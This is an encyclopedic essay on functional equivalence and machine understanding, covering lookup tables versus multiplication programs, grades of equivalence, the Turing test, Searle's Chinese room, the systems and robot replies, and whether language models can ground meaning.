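# Functional Equivalence and Understanding: The Chinese Room, the Lookup Table and the Evidence That Could Tell Them Apart

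## What functional equivalence and understanding mean

Two systems, such as two circuits or a computer model and the person it models, are functionally equivalent if they have the same function. In the philosophy of mind, the term is part of a long dispute over whether a system understands if it gives the answers that someone who understands would give. Two thought experiments have shaped the dispute. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering Chinese questions by following rules. A year later, Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. Both produce good answers, but by quite different means.

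### Two ways to multiply

Suppose two sealed devices can each multiply any pair of two-digit numbers. There are 90 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, and so 8,100 ordered pairs. One device contains a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with its output. When someone enters 47 × 36, the device finds the entry for that pair and displays 1,692.

The other device runs a program, a finite set of formal rules that computes outputs through intermediate steps. This program follows the rules of long multiplication. To multiply 47 by 36, the device multiplies 7 by 6 to get 42, writes the 2 and carries the 4. It then multiplies 4 by 6 and adds the carried 4 to get 28, which makes the first row 282. Next, it multiplies 47 by 3 to get 141 and shifts the result one place to the left, which makes the second row 1,410. It adds the two rows to get 1,692.

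The two devices display the same answer for all 8,100 pairs. The table device stores 8,100 products and no rules of arithmetic. The program device stores the hundred products of single digits and a few rules for carrying, shifting and adding. It looks up single-digit products and calculates the answer from them. While doing so, it passes through states that have no counterpart in the table device, such as the one in which it holds a carried 4.

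If someone types in 123 × 45, the table has no entry for it, but the program repeats its usual steps over one more column and reaches 5,535. Covering pairs of three-digit numbers would take another 810,000 table entries but no new rules in the program. Damage also affects the devices differently. Overwriting the table's entry for 47 × 36 makes one answer wrong, while overwriting the program's stored product for 7 × 6 makes 324 answers wrong, one for each pair of two-digit numbers with a 7 in the first and a 6 in the second.

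These devices have input-output equivalence over two-digit numbers, meaning that they would give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, whatever happens inside them. This equivalence depends on which numbers the devices accept. If the keypads accept only two digits per number, no keystroke will ever reveal the difference between two undamaged devices, but a third digit would reveal it if the keypads allowed one.

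### Grades of equivalence

In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can explain an information-processing machine. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. Marr's example is a cash register, which should add because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill, that paying for two piles separately gives the same total, and that a refund cancels a purchase. Together those conditions define addition. The level of representation and algorithm covers the numerals and steps the machine uses. The hardware level covers its physical parts. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the register's transistors, and two programmers once built an unbeatable noughts-and-crosses player out of Tinkertoys.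 The two multipliers are the same at the computational level but differ at the level of the algorithm.

Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, uses switching circuits to show that procedure and parts can vary independently. In 1938 the engineer Claude Shannon described a circuit that conducts when one, three or four of its four relays close, and stays off when none or two do. The original design took 20 switches and a simplified one took 14. The two versions compute the same function with the same kind of part, arranged differently. Dawson also describes two circuits whose logical operations are arranged identically but built from different parts. One uses a single special relay for each operation, while the other uses a small cluster of AND, OR and NOT gates.

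In *Computation and Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1984) turned such comparisons into a standard for psychological models. A model is weakly equivalent to a person if it computes the same input-output function. Strong equivalence also requires the same algorithm running on the same functional architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations. Looking up an answer in a table is itself an algorithm, and it requires an architecture that can fetch a symbol given its address. The tape machine that Alan Turing described in the 1930s has no such operation and would have to simulate it with others. Saying that a device "only looks up the answer" is therefore a claim about its internal process, and the claim could be false even if the device's outputs are perfect.

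Psychologists can test for more than weak equivalence without examining the brain. Pylyshyn, in the lecture notes *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), describes an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people memorised a few letters, then saw a single letter and pressed a button to report whether it belonged to the set. Response times rose steadily with the size of the set, which suggests that people check the letters one by one. The rise was equally steep whether or not the letter belonged to the set. A search that stopped at a match would, on average, check only about half the set when the letter was in it, so people seem to check the whole set either way. Pylyshyn adds that disagreements about the result persist. Still, many mechanisms would produce the same yes and no answers, and the timing helps to choose among them. Timing is observable too, so a claim of input-output equivalence has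 to specify whether delays count as part of the output.

Organisational equivalence is a stricter relation. Two systems have it when they give the same outputs and their internal states cause one another, and cause outputs, in the same pattern. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, describes a simple machine in which a wheel clicks through three positions, one a second, unless a lever stops it, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. Three relays that step in the same order would share the wheel's organisation. A wheel with six positions, whose lamp lights in two positions three clicks apart, would not share it, although an observer who saw only the lever and the lamp could never tell the two wheels apart.

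Organisational equivalence requires the same steps and the same causal relations between them. In the program device, the carried 4 makes the next digit an 8 instead of a 4. A third multiplier could fetch its answer from a table and print the rows of a long multiplication beside it for show. It would display the same steps, but they would play no part in producing the answer. Whether two systems match also depends on how finely one describes their states. The child and the cash register match at the level of columns and carries, but not at the level of neurons and transistors. A prior question is when a physical thing counts as carrying out a computation. David Chalmers (2002), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, argues that nobody can justify computation's role in the study of the mind without answering it.

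Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, find Pylyshyn's strong equivalence too strict for comparing brains with computers, since the networks behind current language models are unlikely to run a brain's algorithm and do not need to. They propose a grade in between. Two systems match at this grade to the extent that both show seven features of working a problem out:

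- producing attempts and revising them
- returning to the same material over time
- tolerating uncertainty
- responding to resistance from the material
- judging which problems deserve the effort
- answering to other people
- changing as a practitioner through the practice

They call this grade "strong equivalence" and rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence", so "strong equivalence" now has two meanings. The features must help produce the answer, not just appear in the output. Richardson and colleagues point out that the written reasoning of language models often fails to reflect the computation that produced the answer, which is the same flaw the third multiplier has.

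Their grade suits research and invention better than comprehension. A fluent reader understands a plain sentence without drafts, dead ends or discussion. The grade also doesn't distinguish between the two original multipliers, since neither attempts, fails and revises.

### Behaviourism, functionalism and the Turing test

Which grade matters depends on what one thinks a mind is. Behaviourism holds that anything with the same dispositions to behave as a being with a mind has the same kind of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the view that a state is a thought, a desire or a pain because of its role, which is determined by its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. Functionalism is the more demanding view because it requires the right relations to other mental states. A belief that it is raining leads someone to fetch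 an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and have a belief about where the umbrella is. A system that lacked these interacting states but still fetched umbrellas at the right moments would satisfy a behaviourist but not a functionalist. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* draws the same contrast in general terms, noting that some possible systems have mental states according to behaviourism but not according to functionalism.

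Stevan Harnad recalls a classroom demonstration from the 1960s in which the psychologist D. O. Hebb showed what behaviourism seems to leave out. Hebb would present the numbers 7 and 2, then remind the class that their response would depend on whether somebody had told them earlier to subtract, add or multiply. Something inside them must have carried the instruction forward. Harnad concedes that the demonstration is not decisive, because one can treat "subtract, 7, 2" as a single long input with 5 as the rote response. That reply is fair, and it is why input-output equivalence has to cover sequences of inputs. Likewise, a lookup table that can hold a conversation must pair each reply with the whole conversation so far.

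Functionalists disagree about how much a system's inner structure matters. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Michael Pelczar says that on the mainstream version, the detailed processing throughout the brain matters, so an artificial brain with the right inputs and outputs could still lack a mind because of its internal wiring. Pelczar defends a minority version on which the wiring is irrelevant. On this version, any system whose outputs depend on its inputs as a human brain's motor neurons depend on its sensory neurons would have the same thoughts and beliefs as that brain. Calling a view "functionalist" therefore leaves open whether it requires organisational equivalence or only sameness of inputs and outputs.

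The best-known behavioural procedure is the Turing test. Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to decide which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In the version most people now have in mind, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The game examines only outputs, and Dawson concludes that it can establish only weak equivalence. Strictly, it establishes less than that, because each game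 samples only a few of the possible conversations.

### Three senses of "understand"

Searle is concerned with knowing what words mean. An English speaker knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but a person who merely matches Chinese characters by shape does not know what any of them refers to, however good their answers are.

People also use "understanding" to mean grasping why something is so. A pupil can work out 47 × 36 correctly, and know what every numeral on the page means, without knowing why the second row moves one place to the left. It moves because the 3 in 36 stands for thirty. A teacher would say that this pupil can do multiplication but does not yet understand it.

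Understanding can also mean the conscious experience of meaning, which is the difference between hearing a sentence in a language one speaks and hearing the same sounds before learning it. Some philosophers think nothing could understand without this experience, while others treat the two separately. Pelczar, for example, identifies thoughts and beliefs with input-output properties, but claims only that the laws of nature tie experience to such properties. Somebody could accept that a machine knows what words mean and deny that it experiences anything, or could grant that it knows the vocabulary and doubt whether it grasps why its proofs work. Much of the disagreement over particular systems comes from people using "understanding" in different senses.

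Searle's critics also objected that understanding comes in degrees, and that in many cases it is a matter for decision whether to use the word at all. Searle agrees but thinks this makes no difference, because his argument needs only clear cases at either end. He understands English stories, French ones less well, German ones less well still, and Chinese ones not at all, while a car and an adding machine understand nothing. He puts the programmed computer at zero, with the adding machine. By that standard neither multiplier understands multiplication, and the program's advantage over the table must be something other than understanding. Searle's reply answers the complaint that "understand" is too vague to argue about, but it does not show where a system that converses fluently belongs, because his opponents dispute whether such a system is a clear case at all.

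### Constituting understanding and being evidence of it

The claim that functional equivalence "shows" understanding can mean two things. It can mean that being equivalent in the relevant way is all there is to understanding. Or it can mean that equivalence is good evidence of understanding, as a fever is good evidence of an infection but is not the infection itself.

A single possible system with the right outputs and no understanding would refute the claim that matching outputs constitute understanding, even if nobody could ever build it. The claim that matching outputs are evidence of understanding could still hold, as long as such systems are rare or impracticable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* reads Turing as making only this weaker claim, that a machine which can hold up its end of a conversation gives us good grounds to credit it with intelligence.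 Those grounds are much stronger after many long sessions against skilled interrogators than after one short session against novices. A later discovery can also destroy them. The philosopher James Moor gives the example of finding out that a person had been operating the machine by remote control.

How much a system's answers prove depends on what else is known about the system. If a device correctly multiplies a thousand randomly drawn pairs of numbers, it could be using either a table or a program. If it is also known to have room for only 500 stored numbers, the same answers almost rule out a table of products. They are still only evidence of a program, because producing those answers is not the same as running one.

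## A person who answers in Chinese by following rules

Even if we were certain that a device runs a program and does not merely look up its answers, running the program might still involve no understanding. In 1980, Searle set out to prove that running a program is never enough on its own for understanding, however good its answers are and however it reaches them.

### The room

Searle's target was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Most people would say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it used a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants, to infer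 details missing from the story.

According to Searle, supporters of what he calls strong AI claim that such a machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories. Weak AI, which he does not dispute, treats programs only as tools for studying the mind. Schank did describe his program as understanding stories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant that it could build a linked chain of causes representing what happened in them. By 2015 he was arguing that no computer could understand what someone told it.

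To test a theory of the mind, Searle suggests imagining that one's own mind worked as the theory claims. So he imagines himself as the operator, locked in a room, knowing no Chinese and unsure whether he could even tell Chinese writing from Japanese. He receives three batches of Chinese writing:

- a batch that the people outside call "a script"
- a batch that they call "a story", with rules in English for correlating it with the script
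- a batch that they call "questions", with more English rules for correlating it with the other two and for handing back certain symbols in response

The people outside call the symbols the operator hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program", but he doesn't know these names. The rules are formal, which means he can identify every symbol by its shape alone.

Under a much simplified rule, he might search the story for a particular string of characters and put a tick on his scratch paper if he finds it. Under a later rule, he might hand back one symbol if there is a tick and another if there isn't. The string could mean "burned to a crisp" and the first symbol could mean "no", but he could follow both rules perfectly without knowing that. The tick is an intermediate state, like the carried 4 in long multiplication, so the operator, unlike Block's machine, does more than look up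 recorded replies.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any native speaker would. Eventually he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his Chinese answers are as good as his English ones. Nobody who saw only the answers could tell that he speaks no Chinese. The same person is answering the same kinds of questions equally well in both languages, yet he knows what the English words mean and has no idea what the Chinese ones mean. Searle concludes that the operator can have the program and the right answers without any understanding, and that Schank's computer understands nothing either, since it has nothing that the operator lacks.

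Searle is more cautious about the claim that programs explain human understanding. He admits that he has not proved it false and calls it an empirical possibility, but says nobody has given any reason to believe it.

### Earlier versions

Others had imagined similar scenes. In the *Monadology*, Leibniz described a thinking machine large enough to walk into, like a mill. A visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written in plain language for a person to carry out by hand. That person wouldn't need to know how to play chess, or even that the symbols were chess moves.

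The closest forerunner is *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), a Soviet short story in which 1,400 young mathematicians gather in Lenin Stadium for a "purely mathematical game". For several hours, each does small calculations on binary numbers and passes the results to a neighbour. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

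In Searle's version, one person carries out every step and can report, in English, that he has understood nothing. A visitor to Leibniz's mill can only look at the machinery, and each of Dneprov's mathematicians does so little that nobody would expect any of them to know Portuguese.

### The argument in three lines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument roughly as follows:

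1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. The operator could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Strong AI makes a claim about every system that runs the program, so one exception refutes it. The word "thereby" excludes operators who already knew Chinese. Most of the dispute is about what counts as the system, because according to the systems reply, the whole room should understand, not the operator.

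The argument proves less than people often suppose. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) rejects strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program must be thinking because there is nothing more to thinking than having the right program. He stresses that he has not tried to show that computers cannot think. Two AI researchers, Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt, conceded in 2002 that he had refuted the thesis that any program able to pass the Turing test must understand. They instead defended the thesis that a computer can be programmed to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding, and they thought some existing programs already did.

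### Why a better program would not help

Searle applies his argument to any computer simulation of human mental life, including Schank's program, ELIZA (an early conversation program) and SHRDLU (which discussed a simulated world of toy blocks). He writes that it "is not the point at all" that two systems can give the same answers by different methods, one with understanding and one without. If that were the point, a defender of strong AI could reply that Schank had chosen the wrong method and that a better program would understand. Searle answers that a person could follow the better program too and still understand nothing.

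If Searle is right, a system could match both a Chinese speaker's answers and their internal steps, as far as a program can specify them, and still not understand Chinese. Someone who thinks that understanding depends on having the right program can therefore agree that a lookup table understands nothing, but has to disagree with Searle about the room.

Ten years later he applied the argument to neural networks, in which many simple units work at the same time. A machine that takes one step at a time can compute any function that such a network can, so the operator could do the network's work alone. This guarantees only that the operator and the network produce the same outputs. Someone who thinks a system's organisation matters has no reason to accept that what is true of the operator is true of the network.

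Searle's "Chinese gym" deals with this complaint better. He imagines a hall full of people who speak only English and who together carry out the operations of the network's units and connections. The hall has the network's organisation, and nobody in it understands Chinese. But as in Dneprov's stadium, no one person carries out every step, so Searle can no longer rely on the report of someone who has. He has to rely on a judgement about the hall as a whole.

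### From symbols to meaning

Searle later put the argument in a more general form. It appears in *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter he published in 1984, and in the 1990 article, where it runs approximately like this:

1. Computer programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

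Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and semantics means what the symbols are about. A person who wishes for a cold beer has a thought about beer, whatever words go through their head. A computer might follow a rule to erase a 1 when it is in a certain state, and the rule works the same way whether the 1 stands for a number, a beer or nothing.

Searle uses the thought experiment to support the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he calls this premise a "simple logical truth". In the 1990 article he says that it is true by definition at one level, but he also presents it as something the room demonstrated. These descriptions are hard to combine, because a premise that is true by definition needs no demonstration. If it is instead a substantial claim about what a running computer can have, the argument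 depends on whether the room supports it.

In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and they doubt that traditional programs will ever produce a mind, because the brain works so differently. But they think his premise that syntax can never be enough for understanding begs the question. Traditional AI research rested on the hypothesis that the right manipulation of symbols, with the right connections to inputs and outputs, would produce the same mental states that people have. Searle's premise assumes that this hypothesis is false.

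The Churchlands illustrate the mistake with a parallel argument about light. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic could have replied that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone can never amount to luminance. As proof, the critic could have moved a magnet up and down in a dark room and pointed out that the room stayed dark. The moving magnet does give off electromagnetic waves, but it would have to move about 10¹⁵ times faster for anybody to see them, so the experiment doesn't show that Maxwell was wrong. The Churchlands think the Chinese room argument similarly relies on people's ignorance of what understanding is.

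Searle replies that light has a physical explanation, while formal symbols have no physical powers beyond triggering the next step of the program. He adds that nothing in the symbols gives them a particular meaning. The operator could treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game while somebody looking in through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. If the Churchlands mean the physical machine and not the symbols, Searle says, they have abandoned strong AI, which holds that the physical details don't matter.

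Several critics think this argument overlooks the difference between a program and a computer that is running it. Chalmers makes the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false because following a recipe sets off physical processes that the written recipe only describes. Running a program also sets off physical processes that its code only describes.

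The parody is an incomplete answer, because a recipe, unlike a program, specifies its ingredients, but it does expose a gap in Searle's reply. A pattern of causes can be physical without depending on one particular material, as when three relays share the organisation of a clicking wheel. Defenders of strong AI can therefore say that the pattern matters rather than the material. Searle is right that the symbols in a rule book mean nothing by themselves. The two sides disagree about whether the same is true of the activity that the rules bring about, and the operator's ignorance of Chinese does not settle that question.

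### What Searle thinks understanding needs

Searle thinks machines can think, because people are machines and they think. He argues that brains cause minds, so anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. In the same way, a diesel engine that drives a car at seventy-five miles an hour needs at least the power output of a petrol engine that does the same. The chemistry can differ from a brain's. If Martians had minds and only green slime in their heads, the slime would need to have the necessary powers. Silicon chips might have them too, for all anyone knows, but not simply because they were running a program.

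Searle often compares simulating a mind with other simulations. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and a simulated stomach cannot digest a pizza. But some simulations do produce the real thing. A program that simulates a clerk doing long multiplication gets the real answer, so the comparison supports his argument only if understanding is more like digestion than arithmetic. He would reply that a computer only appears to do arithmetic, since one that prints "4" in response to "2 plus 2" does not know that the symbol means four.

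The weakest part of this view is that Searle never identifies the powers in question. He can say that at least some kinds of thirst arise when a substance called angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire, but he has no similar account of understanding. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that the brain's powers seem to lie in how its neurons are connected, which lets them process information. If he is right, a computer might be able to have the same powers. Until somebody identifies the powers, the only way to check whether a Martian or a silicon chip has them is to find out whether it has a mind.

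Searle's later work connects understanding more closely with consciousness. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, he distinguishes between the meaning readers give a written sentence and the intrinsic meaning of a thought, and he identifies intrinsic meaning with conscious thought. The symbols in the room have only the meaning that Chinese readers give them. The link with consciousness is a further claim that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support.

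### Putting the room inside a robot

The operator doesn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. People usually learn what such a word means by seeing, handling and eating hamburgers, which suggests that the room lacks a necessary connection to the world. The robot reply, which Searle associates with Yale, is to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can see, walk about and hammer nails. The philosopher Georges Rey points out that the original room was never functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker, because it matches a speaker's outputs only for written messages, while a speaker can also look at things and act on them.

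Searle first observes that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. Then he moves the operator into the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the operator receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's limbs, but nobody has told him this. When the robot picks up a hamburger, a certain symbol arrives in the room. The operator cannot discover what caused it, so the camera only gives him more symbols to process.

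Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that a program is not enough, but he thought this answer was too quick. It may show that a little man inside the head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, but it doesn't show that every link would fail. Many philosophers hold that what a state means depends on what it is causally connected to. Roughly, a robot has the concept of a kiwi if it uses some state to represent the presence of kiwis and that state has the right causal connection to them. On this theory, no part of the robot needs to know about the connection, just as a cell in the human eye doesn't need to know that it is responding to a bird. Searle rejects such theories. He thinks a causal link makes no difference unless some mind represents it, and his answer to the robot reply will persuade only those who agree with him about this.

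Tim Crane suggests that if the operator memorised the rules and went out to live and act among Chinese speakers, he would probably soon realise what the symbols meant. But Crane accepts that the operator would then have learned this from his contact with the world, not from following the program.

### Learning a language from text alone

In 1990 Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the connection between symbols and the things they are about, for example through perception and action. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, retell his comparison with a person who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters. The person can learn what the characters mean only if some of them connect to something other than symbols, and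 the rest can then build on those. For instance, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn from a definition what a zebra is. Harnad thinks there is more to understanding than grounding, and has argued that a robot with grounded symbols could still lack the feeling of understanding.

The dictionary became a practical problem with large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and can then converse and carry out tasks. The early ones learned from text alone. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, it cannot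 help because it has never had access to bears or to the things one might use against them.

Bender (2025) describes a language as a system of signs that pair form with meaning. A language model's training gives it only the form. She considers it misleading to compare language models with children, because children learn to speak while interacting with other people in a shared situation.

Searle stipulates that his operator's answers are perfect, but the octopus eventually fails to answer convincingly, which makes part of the argument testable. Current language models can give sensible advice about bears, but they have read a great deal about bears, while the octopus had only overheard two people chatting. Their success shows that a learner can get more out of text than the story suggests, but not that they know what a bear is.

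In a 2023 blog post, which Neto (2026) translated into Portuguese as *Experimento mental na Biblioteca Nacional da Tailândia*, Bender proposed a version that people can try for themselves. Someone who cannot read Thai has unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, with plenty of food but nobody to talk to. Bender has removed every book that contains pictures or any writing in another language, and asks whether this person could learn to understand written Thai.

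Some of the people Bender has asked would start by finding the most common strings of characters, which are probably words like "and" or "to". She answers that this would be difficult, because Thai doesn't put spaces between words, and that such words reveal little about what the books say. Others would look for words typical of each section of the library. That would divide up the vocabulary in an interesting way, but the reader still wouldn't know what any of the words meant. A more promising idea is to look for a book whose format shows that it is a translation of one the reader already knows well. Bender objects that this brings in outside information. She accepts that a persistent reader might eventually write something a Thai speaker could understand, but thinks the reader still wouldn't know Thai or be able to learn anything from the books.

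The suggestion about the translated book deserves more attention than Bender gives it. It could work only if the patterns in the Thai text were distinctive enough to identify the book. Bender points out that the reader needs outside knowledge to make the match, but the patterns are there whether or not the reader has that knowledge. This raises the question of how much of a word's meaning they contain.

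### Meaning from the relations between words

Conceptual role theories hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. For example, a state might represent kiwis because it is linked to the states for "bird" and "flightless", and "flightless" is in turn linked to "not" and "able to fly". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended this view for language models in 2022. Van Duijn and colleagues note that many human concepts, such as justice, prime numbers and quarks, have no direct basis in perception, and that text is a good source for the relations between them.

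Some experiments suggest that models do pick up such relations. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that models trained only on text represented colour words in an arrangement similar to that of colours in human perception. A year later, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a small grid world described in text. The model could then apply direction words that were not among the examples. It still succeeded when the researchers rotated the world, but failed when they scrambled the pairing of words and directions. Unlike scrambling, rotation preserves the relations between directions, so the model apparently relied on them.

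Searle's remark about chess and the stock market is a difficulty for this view because the same set of relations can fit more than one set of things. In a rotated world, "north" and "east" are still at right angles, so the relations between the words don't determine which way north is. GPT-3 needed the examples to learn that. A richer set of relations allows fewer interpretations, but it may always allow more than one.

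Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply instead that individual speakers don't have to connect their words to the world themselves. People can refer to the mathematician Peano, or to the Andromeda galaxy, because they belong to a community that has long used those names. Language models learn from that community's writing and may inherit the reference of its words. If so, the word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers when a model uses it. But by the same reasoning, the Chinese characters that the operator hands out also refer to things, and he doesn't know what they mean. Inherited reference might be enough to give a word meaning but not enough for its user to understand it.

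### Models that see and act

Many models now learn from images and sound as well as text, and some also take actions. A model that writes code can run it and check whether it fails. If the model deletes a file, later attempts to open that file will fail, which gives the model some feedback on its use of the word "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the premise of the octopus argument. They also point out that most of the feedback arrives as more text, that it has no lasting effect unless developers train the model on it, and that the model has nothing physical to lose. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether acting in the world changes how these models represent concepts.

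Images have helped less than one might expect, because a model can evidently receive them and still fail to connect some very ordinary words to them. In 2023, models that combined vision with language had trouble with relations as simple as "left of" and "under", and van Duijn and colleagues report that many of the documented problems with such models persisted in 2026.

These models affect the sceptics' arguments differently. Bender and Koller's argument is about systems that learn from form alone, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that has learned which words go with which pictures. Harnad asked for a connection through the senses, and a robot that can recognise and name what its cameras pick up has at least the beginnings of one. Searle's argument is unaffected. If the operator did an image model's calculations by hand, he would receive a photograph as a long list of numbers and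 never find out that it showed a hamburger.

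## The reply that the whole system understands

The operator never learns what the Chinese symbols mean, whether Searle puts him in a room or inside a robot. The most common answer to Searle, the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the operator, who is only part of it, does not.

### The operator as a processor

A computer's processor fetches instructions from memory, carries them out and stores the results. Nobody expects a processor running a tax program to know anything about tax. The operator does the same kind of work, one rule at a time. Everything specific to Chinese is in the rule book, the stored symbols and the notes that build up as he works. If another English speaker took over at lunchtime, the conversation would continue with the same opinions and the same memories of the morning.

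The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter among supporters of the systems reply, along with Block, who denies that the lookup-table machine he devised is intelligent. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden compares the operator to a brain. She says that people understand English, while their brains only make this possible. She also points out that the operator is conscious and a processor is not, so the story leads readers to take the point of view of a component that would not normally have one.

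In 1984 the philosopher David Cole reversed the story by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious and fully aware of the chemicals it received and released. The neurons would find it hard to believe that all this activity added up to understanding English. None of them would understand a word of English, even though Cole does.

The reply is strongest when its supporters say they expected the operator not to understand Chinese. In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), an email debate on this point, the computer scientist Donald Perlis gives an example much like Turing's paper machine. A person plays brilliant chess by following rules about pixels and never learns that there is a game. Perlis says that if strong AI is true, the operator in the Chinese room should be just as ignorant of Chinese. If he is right, the operator would not understand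 Chinese whether strong AI was true or false, so his ignorance cannot help decide which it is.

### Memorising the room

Searle felt "somewhat embarrassed" to answer the systems reply at all, because he could not see how a person who doesn't understand Chinese could come to understand it in combination with bits of paper. His answer, internalisation, gets rid of the paper. The operator memorises the rules and the stored symbols, does all the calculations in his head, and leaves the room to work outdoors. The argument then goes like this:

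1. The operator now contains the whole system, so "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".
2. He still does not understand Chinese.
3. If he does not understand Chinese, no part of him does.
4. Therefore the system does not understand Chinese.

The move outdoors seems fair. Strong AI does not require a program's memory to be on paper, and some philosophers treat notebooks and memories as interchangeable. Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man who has lost much of his memory and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. If the notebook can serve as Otto's memory, then memorizing its contents should not destroy any ability that Otto and the notebook had together. This shows that the system survives the move, but not that the operator would be aware of whatever the system understood.

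Patrick Hayes, another of the four debaters, denies that the operator is running the program. A computer's instructions cause it to change state, while the operator chooses to follow his and can stop when he likes. Hayes thinks the operator is only simulating a computer, as programmers do when they work through their code by hand to find a mistake. If the program were running in the operator's head, Hayes would expect him to fall into a kind of coma while something else took over his ears and mouth. Hayes suggests asking the operator "How's it going?" in English while he is preparing a Chinese answer. If the operator snaps that he is trying to keep track of the rules, the program isn't running.

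Hayes did not convince the others. Block replied that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that obeys them, and that an irritable answer would show only that the implementation was faulty. Perlis pointed out that people interrupt ordinary computer programs all the time. Stevan Harnad asked why it should matter whether a finger or a machine moved the beads on an abacus, if the beads went through the same positions for the same reasons. Hayes admitted that his notion of running a program was not yet exact. Without a better explanation of why a voluntary cause should not count, his objection is hard to reconcile with the idea that a program can run on any suitable physical system.

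A few critics doubt that the operator would remain ignorant. Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, recalls learning multiplication tables by rote and feeling that he understood multiplication better the more he used them. He concedes that a schoolchild has a teacher and real problems to solve, while the operator doesn't know he is answering questions. Most supporters of the systems reply accept that the operator would learn nothing but object to what Searle infers from it.

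### The cleaner and the kidnapped man

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland argues that Searle's original argument is invalid. Searle starts from the premise that no amount of symbol manipulation by the operator enables the operator to understand Chinese, and concludes that it cannot enable the whole system to understand Chinese either. Copeland compares this to concluding that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because Bill, its cleaner, has never done so.

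Copeland calls this a purely logical reply. He claims only that Searle has given no good reason to conclude that Schank's program understood nothing. He agrees with that conclusion, and he does not claim that the system understands Chinese.

In a later version, the company owns taxable assets in Japan but its clerk does not. Damper objects that company law creates organisations so that they can own such assets, and that nothing comparable is true of a room. He also thinks the logical reply adds little, because a supporter of the systems reply can say that the whole system could understand.

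Damper is right about company law, but this does not make the argument valid. To show that a form of argument is invalid, Copeland needs only one case with a true premise and a false conclusion, and it can be about anything. The difference between rooms and companies matters if Searle wants to add a premise. Some inferences from a part to a whole are safe. If Bill weighs more than sixty kilograms, so does the company's whole workforce, because weights add up. Searle would need a similar fact about understanding. Damper's second point is fair if the systems reply is only a claim about what is possible, but as Searle states it, the reply makes the much stronger claim that the system does understand.

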